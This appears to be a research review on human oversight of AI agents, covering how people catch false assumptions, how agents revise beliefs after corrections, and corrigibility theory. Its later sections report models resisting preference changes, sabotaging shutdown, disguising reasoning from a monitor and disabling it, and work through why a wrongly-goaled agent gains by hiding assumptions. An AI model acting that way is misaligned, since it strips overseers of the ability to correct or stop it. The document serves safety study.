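The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. For a children's museum, the agent consistently made the opposite assumption. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site required ticking a box to claim residency, so the agent seems to have taken the easiest path through each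 website. A user reading the plan beforehand would have had little reason to expect an assumption about where they lived.

Participants often checked the work only if the final result looked odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

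#### Three ways to summarise the work

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays of finished work. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The cited summary explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and then the assumptions that affected the answer. For a museum membership, for example, it stated that the agent had assumed no guests.

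The participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They could also consult the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The specification did best, but the comparison is rough. Each display came with different tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 15 of 23 judgements with the specification and nine of 23 with the flowchart. People also spent longest on the specification, which may explain some of its advantage. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

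When participants approved a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because the steps can be sensible even when the agent carries one out badly. For example, "Find the largest folder, check that it has a backup, delete it" is sensible even if the agent checked the wrong folder's backup.

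Six participants praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One liked seeing the other choices the agent could have made, since citations alone encouraged people to follow the agent's path. Another ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find. Others found it hard to relate the list to what the agent had done. Participants turned to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other displays.

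#### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

The third study combined these ideas in one interface. It linked every requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each reviewed four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

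| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after catching one, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence after missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the catch rate stayed at 54%. The whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. In the server example, a 54% catch rate would be only just above the 52% needed for review to break even.

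People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, although the uncertainty range included zero. They also became more confident, especially when they missed an error, though the range for the increase after missed errors only just excluded zero. With the new interface, they were more confident after missing an error than after catching one, so no one could have relied on low confidence as a sign to look again.

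The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace falsely recorded it as met. Participants also tended to check things with a clear answer, such as arithmetic, and could miss errors elsewhere. One reasoned that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so the result was probably right. A list of reasonable assumptions can therefore reassure people about an answer that is wrong for a different reason.

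Lists written by an agent could do worse, since they could contain invented assumptions or leave out important ones. On the other hand, participants could use the web freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces. Several admitted that they wouldn't make this much effort in everyday use.

### Reviewing before the agent acts

The display studies asked people to judge finished answers, which can contain clues that a plan lacks. For example, a total may look too high, or a screenshot may show the wrong date. Before the agent on the server deletes anything, a reviewer has no result to inspect for such clues. A false claim about the backup might therefore be harder to catch than a wrong aquarium price.

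In other ways, the real user has an advantage. Participants had to imagine that the requests were their own, so they couldn't know whether "the user lives outside Washington" was true. Each task also had one official answer. Half of them thought assumptions would be more useful in everyday work than in the study, and three disagreed with some of the listed assumptions. Someone who runs the server may know immediately that nobody ever copied archive.

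Some assumptions don't exist yet when the user reviews the plan. The agent estimated the youth price only after failing to find it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect many assumptions to arise at points that nobody can predict during planning. An agent that lists its assumptions only at the start would miss these. It needs to update the list and show it to the user again before any action that would be hard to undo.

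People probably also tend to approve work because the process looks sensible when they review it before the agent acts. He and colleagues found this tendency in people who read plans before the agent had done anything, with a different agent and different tasks. There is also no obvious reason why a green tick beside "archive has a backup" would be less persuasive before the deletion than after it.

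### How developers approve actions

In everyday use, people also decide how closely to read each request. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They asked how carefully the developers reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. The actions included running destructive commands, reading passwords and other secrets, and changing production systems.

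Overall, 64% of the developers often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others. Reviewing code can't replace reviewing actions, because an agent can delete a database without changing a line of code. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

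Developers who knew about the risks of agents didn't seem to review their actions more carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions less carefully. This fits Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval more often.

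These are people's own estimates of their habits, and some of the approvals may have been sensible, since a developer working on a disposable copy of a project has little reason to study every command. But 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. Developers seem to want the agent to ask at consequential points, even if they approve many routine requests without much thought.

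Developers who read diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review. They may simply be more careful people. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check, and a stated premise beside a command could do the same.

#### Putting the effort into planning

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using agents on their own projects, then analysed 102 Reddit discussions. Developers in these discussions often focused their effort on planning so that the agent would need less supervision later. Some had the agent question them until it understood the task. Others had one model write a plan and another criticise it, and treated disagreements as a sign of gaps or weak assumptions.

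Answering a question from the agent takes more thought than approving a list, because the developer has to supply information. For example, a developer can't answer "Where is the copy of archive?" with a yes. However, the study did not measure how many false assumptions these methods caught. The researchers also chose the Reddit threads with the most material on supervision, so the people in them were probably more careful than most.

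Once the agent starts, developers often stop watching. Some of the 19 participants described waiting as a separate stage of their work, in which they planned another task or watched YouTube. For these developers, approving the plan may be the last chance to correct an assumption before the agent acts on it. But one participant said that a plan can't capture everything they want. The agent fills some gaps by guessing, and the participant discovers the guesses only when reviewing the finished work. If a developer intends to stop watching, the harness should at least stop the agent before an irreversible step that depends on a new guess.

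### Making false assumptions easier to catch

A review display should distinguish between what the agent confirmed, what it failed to find, and what the evidence contradicts. For the server, "Backup: none found in the log since March" is more useful than "Backup: assumed" because the user can see where the agent looked and reply that the company keeps older logs elsewhere. It may also be easier to interpret than "95% likely". Chen and colleagues concluded from earlier research that numerical probabilities can confuse people, although the evidence on the best alternative was mixed.

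A premise should get a green tick only if there is more to support it than the agent's own claim, such as a restore test run by the harness. Without such a check, it should stay marked as unconfirmed, however plausible it looks.

When a plan depends on an assumption, the agent can also show what it would do if the assumption were false, such as copying the archive before deleting it. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked to see alternatives, and Chen and colleagues list the ability to compare several solutions among the features of a transparent system. The idea is promising, but these studies didn't test whether showing alternatives by itself raises the catch rate.

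The agent should show each premise next to the action that depends on it, because a list at the top of a long conversation is easy to forget by the time the agent asks for permission to delete something. The list should also be short, with the most important unconfirmed premises first, as one participant suggested. But two participants worried that a very short list meant the agent had left things out. The agent could show three premises and add that it has confirmed nine others, which the user can open and inspect.

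Asking users to supply a fact instead of agreeing with one may reduce careless approval, but it takes more effort. A study by He and colleagues found that involvement in planning increased users' mental demand and frustration. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least half of the listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. It seems best to save such questions for steps the agent can't undo.

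People were faster and more confident with the interface that listed assumptions, but they caught exactly as many wrong answers as before. Satisfaction surveys would not have shown this. A better test is to put some false premises into practice plans and separately count the false premises reviewers catch and the true ones they reject.

When reviewers find a false premise, they need a way to change it. Three participants in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to edit requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. Editing assumptions might also avoid some of the damage that He and colleagues saw when people edited plans step by step. For example, a user may know that nobody copied the archive folder but not know how the agent divides its work into actions. If the user changes "archive has a backup" to "archive has no backup", the agent can work out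 the new steps itself.

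## Carrying a correction through beliefs and plans

When the user says "that folder is not backed up", the agent has to withdraw the conclusions it drew from the assumed backup and replace the steps that relied on them. It may have concluded that a mistaken deletion would be harmless, and then that tonight's data import would fit on the disk once the files were deleted. If it revises too little, it will still delete the files. It also has to keep the work that the correction doesn't affect, such as its measurements of other folders, to avoid redoing hours of sound work.

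### A record of reasons

Programs could do this long before language models existed. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores each conclusion with its justification, meaning the beliefs from which the program derived it. When one belief changes, the system follows these records to find out what else has to change. For the server, the record might look like this:

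| | Belief or step | Justification | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archive has a backup | Assumed, as long as there is no reason to believe 2 | Withdrawn |
| 2 | Archive has no backup | None at first, then the user's statement | Believed |
| 3 | Archive holds 400 GB | Folder listing | Kept |
| 4 | No program is using archive | List of running programs | Kept |
| 5 | Someone could restore the deleted files | 1 | Withdrawn |
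| 6 | Delete archive | 3, 4 and 5 | Withdrawn |
| 7 | Tonight's import will fit | 3 and 6 | Withdrawn |

The user's statement gives row 2 a justification, which removes the justification for row 1. Rows 5, 6 and 7 then lose their justification in turn. Rows 3 and 4 stay because they rest on observations unrelated to the backup.

Withdrawing a belief is different from believing the opposite. Without row 5, the agent has no reason to think anyone could restore the files, but a colleague may still have a copy. If the agent had already recorded that copy as a second justification for row 5, the deletion would have stayed in the plan. If the agent now copies archive to the second disk, row 5 gets a new justification, and rows 6 and 7 return without the agent working them out again.

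Doyle's system also rejects circular support. Once the backup is gone, "it is safe to delete archive" and "we could restore it" can't remain beliefs just because each supports the other.

### Comparing plans under different assumptions

A system of this kind describes only one state of belief at a time. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) objected that this makes it extremely difficult to compare two equally plausible solutions. Even trying a different assumption means introducing a contradiction, which the program can't remove afterwards. His alternative gives each conclusion a label listing the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows.

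Suppose the agent is considering four assumptions: the archive has a backup (B), the second disk has room (R), nobody will need the files (N), and the files will compress to half their size (C). The conclusion in question is that a plan frees enough space without losing anything people need.

| Plan | Sets of assumptions under which it works |
|---|---|
| Delete archive | {B} or {N} |
| Copy archive to the second disk, then delete it | {R} |
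| Compress archive | {C} |

To see whether a plan works in some situation, the program checks whether the assumptions that hold there include one of the plan's sets. The agent can also record the correction as an assumption, U, that the user is right about the backup. B and U can't both be true, so the program lists {B, U} as a "nogood", a combination to avoid. If the agent accepts U, deletion works only if nobody will need the files, which no one can check, whereas copying depends on free space, which the agent can check in a second. The labels also preserve what the agent would do if the user were wrong.

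De Kleer concedes that his system takes extra effort to control when the program needs only one solution, but this matters little for a plan with only a few critical assumptions. A more serious limit is that neither system can withdraw a conclusion if nobody recorded that it depended on the backup.

### What a language model has instead

Most language-model agents keep their working beliefs as text. A correction adds a sentence to the conversation but leaves the old belief in place, along with everything the agent wrote because of it. Nothing links the planned step "delete archive" to the belief "archive has a backup", so the model has to work out the connection again whenever it chooses an action.

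Adding a memory program doesn't necessarily help. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined LightMem, which stores notes from past conversations. When new information made an old note out of date, the program found that note among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time. Of the notes it found, it marked only 3.3% for updating.

Some recent designs add the missing links from outside. In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a language model sorts each utterance into operations such as supporting, undermining or revising a claim, and a conventional program updates the dependencies. To avoid withdrawing too much, *TRACE* (2026) first identifies older statements that a new observation might invalidate, then checks whether each one conflicts with it. For example, a change of destination can invalidate advice about the old one, but a later chat about trains doesn't cancel an itinerary. A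 model makes both judgements, so the system can still miss a dependency.

### Editing the model itself

Developers can also try to change a belief in the model's weights. In model editing, they usually train the model briefly to give a new answer to one prompt and hope that related answers will change to match. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argued that researchers had not settled which related answers should change. They listed 12 problems, including edits so drastic that nobody can work out their consequences.

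Four of the others are about what a rational agent would believe after an edit. The right conclusion depends on background beliefs, so a missing backup means less to someone who thinks the company copies everything twice. A correction can also fit many possible worlds. The backup job may never have run, or it may skip large folders, and each possibility has different implications for the folder next to archive. Edits usually come without context, such as who supplied the fact and on what evidence. Finally, keeping beliefs coherent takes effort, and an agent that traced every consequence of an edit would never free the disk.

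Three more problems make edits hard to test. People struggle to say how strongly one fact supports another, and many claims are too vague to label as true or false. For example, "Archive is backed up" might mean that it is backed up every night or that it was backed up once in March. Most tests also replace a true belief with a false one, but users want to replace false beliefs with true ones, which earlier work had found harder.

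The last four concern whether a language model has beliefs to edit. It may imitate many speakers with different views, or it may be more like a database, whose owners are responsible for keeping it consistent. A few rounds of training on one answer may not trigger any process the model has for revising its beliefs. And a model can express confidence through the probability it assigns to its words or by stating it ("I am 80% sure"), so an edit may change one but not the other.

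To get a definite standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about an artificial world in which, for example, a person's university affected their likely occupation. A separate statistical model calculated what a rational agent should believe after each edit. The edited model always gave the new fact correctly, but when the edit should have changed a related answer, accuracy on that answer fell from 97% to 1%. In one case the model gave a woman's new university correctly but still gave her most likely occupation as Hollywood producer, when it should have changed to politician.

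That result is now of historical interest, since the model was tiny and the researchers thought a larger one might do better. Their test is still a good one for agents, though. After a correction, a person can ask the agent about tonight's import as well as the backup.

### How far a correction in the conversation reaches

Overseers normally correct an agent by telling it something, and this works fairly well for the fact itself. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept getting wrong. Asking again in a new chat fixed none of them, but putting the right answer into the conversation fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Questioning the model's answer without supplying the right one does less. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a Claude model that had answered an answerable question wrongly kept its answer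 57% to 59% of the time when users queried it, and switched to the right one only 12% to 24% of the time. A correction that states the fact, such as "There is no backup", is therefore better than one that only asks "Are you sure?"

Beliefs that a correction affects but doesn't mention are harder to update. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier belief without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work later reports a broken leg. The researchers then asked whether the user still cycles, made a request that assumed so, and asked for a commuting plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the ordinary models, at 55.2% overall. When the change and the old belief concerned different things, like the leg and the bicycle, it recognised the problem 69% of the time and allowed for it in a plan 55% of the time, but rejected the false assumption in a request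 only 14% of the time. An agent that has accepted the correction might still comply when a colleague writes, "Since archive is backed up, clear out its subfolders too."

These scenarios are harder than an explicit correction because the user only hints at the change, but people who correct an agent explicitly rarely spell out the consequences either. The researchers' memory system, CUPMEM, looks for affected beliefs as soon as new information arrives and marks each one as active, stale or unknown. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. However, an agent can still make a wrong plan when its memory is right. On open requests such as the commuting plan, CUPMEM scored only 32% to 43%, below Gemini's scores without it.

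Corrections also have to survive a long conversation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave eight models 414 tasks in coding, mathematics, database queries and tool use:

| How the user gave the task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with extra clarification | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with one requirement replaced | 49.9% |
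| Spread out, with a change proposed and then rejected | 47.4% |

Replacing a requirement lowered accuracy only slightly more than the same amount of neutral conversation did, so most of the loss came from the added length. But 31% of the new errors after a replacement contained the old requirement. Four more rounds of clarification lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points in the four models tested for this. Rejected proposals were worse, appearing in 60% of the new errors that followed them. If a user says "maybe there's a copy on tape... no, there isn't", the agent could still act as if the copy existed.

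Writing the change into the task also helped. The models got 90.9% right when a single message stated the revised task directly, and 85.1% when it gave the original task and then the change.

### Replacing only the affected steps

After a correction, the agent has to decide which finished work to keep, patch or discard. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, found that language models do this badly when they judge one step at a time, and proved that no fixed rule can always do it well by looking at each step alone. In the server example, the step "schedule tonight's import" doesn't mention a backup, so on its own it looks the same whether or not the deletion it relies on is still in the plan. Any rule that considers only the step itself will sometimes keep a step that has failed or discard a sound one.

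Chowdhury asks the model only once, about what has changed, and has a conventional program follow the recorded dependencies. In artificial plans with shared steps, when GPT-4o judged each step, it captured 28% of the possible savings over starting again and reused 30 outdated results. With the single question, it captured all the savings and reused no outdated results. On travel-planning tasks, keeping everything that was still valid cost 43% less than starting again.

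The changes in these tests were changes to users' wishes, generated from templates or paraphrased by a model. The method also needs a complete record of dependencies, which Wu's code-rewriting system lacked when changing one assumption broke the code for another. Discarding a result also doesn't undo an action that has already changed the server.

In another test with GPT-5, Chowdhury kept the completed work but varied what the agent could read. The agent passed 52% of tasks when given a short statement of what was done and what remained, but 11% when given the full message history, which was no better than after a restart. So after a correction, the harness should probably write a new brief that includes "archive has no backup" and move the old conversation to a log.

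Training can teach a model to withdraw steps whose premises have failed, but it can also teach the model to withdraw steps that are still justified. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) tested small models on simulated office work in which premises failed partway through. Untrained models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have, while trained ones withdrew 46% to 86%. However, one trained model also withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had another sufficient justification. Models whose training included such cases withdrew at most one. Even so, one of these models proposed something the rules forbade in 30% to 53% of episodes, depending on the test set.

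### When the correction may be wrong

The user may be thinking of a different server. The agent should therefore treat a correction as evidence from a witness who is usually right, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

P(no backup | user says so) = P(user says so | no backup) × P(no backup) / P(user says so)

Suppose the agent thought there was a 5% chance of no backup. The user has a 90% chance of saying there is no backup if there is none, and a 10% chance of saying so by mistake if there is one. The overall chance of hearing the correction is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, so the probability of no backup after hearing it is 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%.

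The agent can still think that a backup probably exists, but it should change its plan. Using the earlier time estimates, deleting without copying first would now lose 321 minutes on average, while copying first would lose only 30. If the user repeats the claim from memory, that adds little evidence because it comes from the same source. A restore test would add much more.

Contesting the correction makes sense when the agent has strong evidence of its own. If it restored a file from the backup this morning, it might have put the chance that there is no backup at 0.1%, and the user's statement would raise this to 0.9%. On average, deleting the folder would then lose about 9 minutes, copying it would lose 30, and asking a five-minute question that prompts the user to check properly would lose 5.3. The agent should say, "I restored a file from archive's backup this morning. Are you thinking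 of a different folder?" and leave the folder alone until it gets an answer.

The agent should be quicker to contest a correction that removes a safeguard. If the user wrongly denies that there is a backup, the agent wastes half an hour making a copy, but the files may be lost if the user wrongly insists that one exists. Similarly, in Abouzahra's simulation, an unverified message can stop the agent or reduce its authority, but text in a document can't increase that authority.

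#### Making a disagreement clear

An agent that disagrees with the user also has to make sure the user notices. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models respond when a request for study materials or academic papers contains a false statement. The models pushed back in 65% of responses, often indirectly, and 29% of all responses mixed pushback with praise or agreement.

The researchers then showed such responses to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the false statements before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably made the ratings more accurate. Even then, they rated the statement inaccurate only 47% and 44% of the time, respectively, compared with 29% in both groups after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only responses that began with agreement and then pushed back indirectly produced a significant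 correction.

The statements came from academic exams, and the responses averaged 47 lines, of which two or three were pushback. Participants were also busy picking out search terms. Someone reading about a server they run knows the subject better and has more reason to read carefully. Still, for English and German speakers at least, an agent should open with "I think archive does have a backup" rather than put "you may also wish to verify the backup status" in its fourth paragraph.

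### How widely and how long a correction applies

The correction "That folder is not backed up" states a fact about the server, so it holds for every user and every task involving the archive folder until someone makes a backup. "Assume there's no backup for this drill" applies only until the task ends. "I don't trust that backup system" is one user's judgement, and the agent shouldn't apply it to other users' work without telling them. If the scope is unclear and the correction only adds caution, applying it too widely does little harm. An edit to the model's weights has the widest scope, since it could affect other users of the model whose own archive folders are backed up.

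*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) argues for keeping the source, object, version and reason with each stored claim, partly because a changed premise can affect plans in other projects. An entry for the server could read: "Archive on server 2 has no backup. Source: the user, from memory, Tuesday. Replaces: a guess from the folder's name. Applies to: all work on server 2. Check again: after the next backup job."

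This makes a mistaken correction much easier to reverse. If the user finds the backup on Thursday, the agent can withdraw Tuesday's statement, follow the links to whatever depended on it, and restore the earlier conclusions that still have support. To do this it needs the old entry, so the harness should keep superseded beliefs as history but prevent the agent from using them as current ones, as *TRACE* does. Models also benefit from knowing where an error is. According to research cited in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), they struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when given its location.

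The reversal should undo only what the mistake caused. In Abouzahra's simulation, a repair has to match the earlier event it repairs and can't clear unrelated obstacles. If a program started using archive on Wednesday, finding the backup on Thursday doesn't make the deletion safe. Automatic repairs can also spread a new mistake. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, when a DeepSeek model had the chance to revise dependent claims, it sometimes passed on an error from further up the chain. An agent can prevent this by accepting an update only after everything the update rests on has passed its checks, but this can also hold back useful updates.

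## Correcting beliefs compared with correcting goals

An overseer can correct an assumption only if the agent reveals it and then accepts the correction. Whether an agent has a reason to do either depends on its goal.

Suppose the agent on the server has the slightly wrong goal of freeing as much space as possible, with no weight given to keeping the user's files. If the user tells it where the largest folders are, it has good reason to listen, because that helps it free space. But it has a reason to object if the user tries to give it a better goal, because the new goal would leave the disk too full by its current standards.

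### Why an agent may resist a new goal

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analysed agents that use a utility function to score outcomes and choose the action with the highest expected score. Suppose the server agent expects to free 900 GB under its present goal, U, but only 300 GB if the user replaces it with the intended goal, U*, which also counts lost files. The change would free 600 GB less, which is a worse outcome under U, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. Learning that the user meant U* all along doesn't remove that reason, because U scores only the gigabytes freed, regardless of what the user intended.

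*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reproduces material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares correcting an AI's goals to offering someone a pill that would make them want to murder people. The person would be happy with the change afterward, but they decide whether to take the pill before it changes what they want.

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum:

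- It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new agents.

They then studied shutdown as a simple case. An agent with an ordinary goal and a shutdown button should meet five conditions:

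1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

An obvious design rewards the agent for its work until someone presses the button, and for shutting down after that. But if the work is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 4, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by alarming them into pressing it. A method called utility indifference adds an adjustment to the shutdown score to keep the two equal:

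adjustment = expected work score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does

An agent with this adjustment shuts down when told to, but it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the agents it builds do the same. It also acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent values building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10 points, because it assumes the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place that happens only on heads. This attempt to correct the agent's goal therefore has much the same effect as giving it a false belief. Soares and colleagues knew of no method that met all five conditions.

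These results concern ideal maximisers, and people disagree about how far they apply to language models. The MIRI material cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* replied that follow-up research found models of similar capability that did not behave this way. The same commenter pointed to a case where a model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which the researcher Neel Nanda attributed mostly to the model's confusion about its instructions. An employee of Palisade Research, which ran that test, answered that models sometimes subverted shutdown even when explicitly told which command took priority. Resistance is therefore worth guarding against, but these tests don't show that every capable agent will resist.

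### Why an agent usually has reason to welcome the truth

An agent can have reason to accept a new fact even when it has reason to resist a new goal. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility as the agent itself calculates it. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the result decades earlier.

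An agent that chooses now has to pick one action for every possible answer to its question. If it learns the answer first, it can pick the best action for each, and nothing stops it from picking the same one every time:

value of choosing now = max over actions of [ Σ P(answer) × value of the action given that answer ]

value of learning first = Σ P(answer) × [ max over actions of the value given that answer ]

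The maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima. The difference is the value of information, which was 28.5 minutes for the question about the backup.

The proof holds for any goal. An agent that cares only about freeing gigabytes benefits from learning which folders are largest. Learning that the archive folder has no backup doesn't help it free more space, so it has no reason to deny the fact, but also no reason to change its plan.

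Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out what the proof assumes. Besides being free, the information must meet several conditions:

- The agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
- Learning the answer does not change what any action is worth in a given situation.
- The decision to learn does not affect which answer is true.
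- The possible things the agent could learn exclude each other and cover every case.

One of Schwarz's counterexamples is a choice between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, so it is rational to choose without reading one. In another, a reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if she expects you to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she expects you not to. If you think the two predictions are equally likely, taking the white box without looking is worth $1 on average. If you looked, you would become convinced that she had predicted it and take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by your estimate before looking. The second example relies on causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes.

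Other work extends or limits the theorem. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves a version for uncertain evidence, which suits an overseer who may be mistaken. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, would replace Good's advice to look first with a rule to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is then rational only when it is a way to do that.

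The theorem also concerns what the agent expects, and a true fact can still mislead it. For example, a log may correctly record that a backup job ran, even though the job wrote an empty file.

### Why an agent may hide its assumptions

Good's theorem applies better to an agent that learns by reading a log than to one that has to ask its overseer. To learn from the overseer, the agent first has to reveal its assumptions, and the overseer may respond by stopping it.

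Suppose an agent with the wrong goal values its plan at 10 points and being stopped at 0. Listing its assumptions would bring corrections that raise the plan's value to 12, but would also raise the chance that the user stops it from 5% to 30%. The expected value of disclosing is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, and that of concealing is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the agent gains by concealing its assumptions even though the corrections would help it. An agent with the right goal has less reason to hide anything, because the plans the user stops will mostly be ones the agent would itself regret.

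Soares and colleagues describe the same incentive in general terms. An agent with goal U that knows its programmers intended U* has a reason to make them think the two are the same. They doubt that penalties for deception would solve this, because the agent would then look for ways to influence its programmers that fall outside the definition of deception. They argue that a system searching for such ways has already gone wrong, even if it finds none.

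An experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) shows some of this behaviour in language models. Three models were given the goal of passing coding tests that they could pass only by exploiting the test cases. They were also told that a second model would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to exploit the tests. The models tried to disguise their reasoning in 16% of runs. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs. The monitor caught almost every attempt to exploit the tests, so the disguises rarely worked. The instructions gave the models a goal that conflicted with the monitor, so these rates don't show how often agents hide things in ordinary work.

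Mistrust can also block corrections in the other direction. If the agent thinks the user would say "there is no backup" to stop the deletion whether or not it was true, the statement gives the agent no information. By Bayes' rule, an agent that put the chance of no backup at 5% would leave it at 5%. The user would have to provide evidence that doesn't depend on trust, such as a failed restore test.

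Successfully correcting an agent's belief can still make the outcome worse for the user. Suppose the agent that cares only about free space learns that archive has a 400 GB backup on the same disk. It can now delete both copies and free twice as much space. The information raised the agent's expected utility, as Good's theorem predicts, but the theorem doesn't apply to the user's expected utility.

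### Deferring to an off switch

One way to reduce the conflict is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. In an assistance game, the agent tries to maximise a person's utility function, which it has to infer from what the person does. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot that is about to take the children to the park, which is on fire. Their mother blocks the door. A robot with the fixed goal of going to the park would push past her, but one that tries to serve her wishes learns from her objection that she doesn't want them to go, and this new belief changes what it does.

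The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies this idea to shutdown. The agent can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0:

- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
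- **Defer to a perfect overseer:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent defers because the overseer will block the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. But suppose the agent falsely believes that the overseer decides at random. Deferring then seems to be worth 1 point, half the average of 2 points from acting, so the agent acts and gets 4 points less on average than if it had deferred.

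More generally, let p be the agent's estimate that the action is good, and e the chance that the overseer blocks a good action or allows a bad one:

value of acting = 20p − 10

value of deferring = 10p − 10e

Deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the agent would be if it acted. An agent that is 60% sure should defer to any overseer who errs less than 40% of the time. Its obedience therefore depends on its beliefs about the overseer as well as its goal. If those beliefs are false, a record of the overseer's past decisions might correct them.

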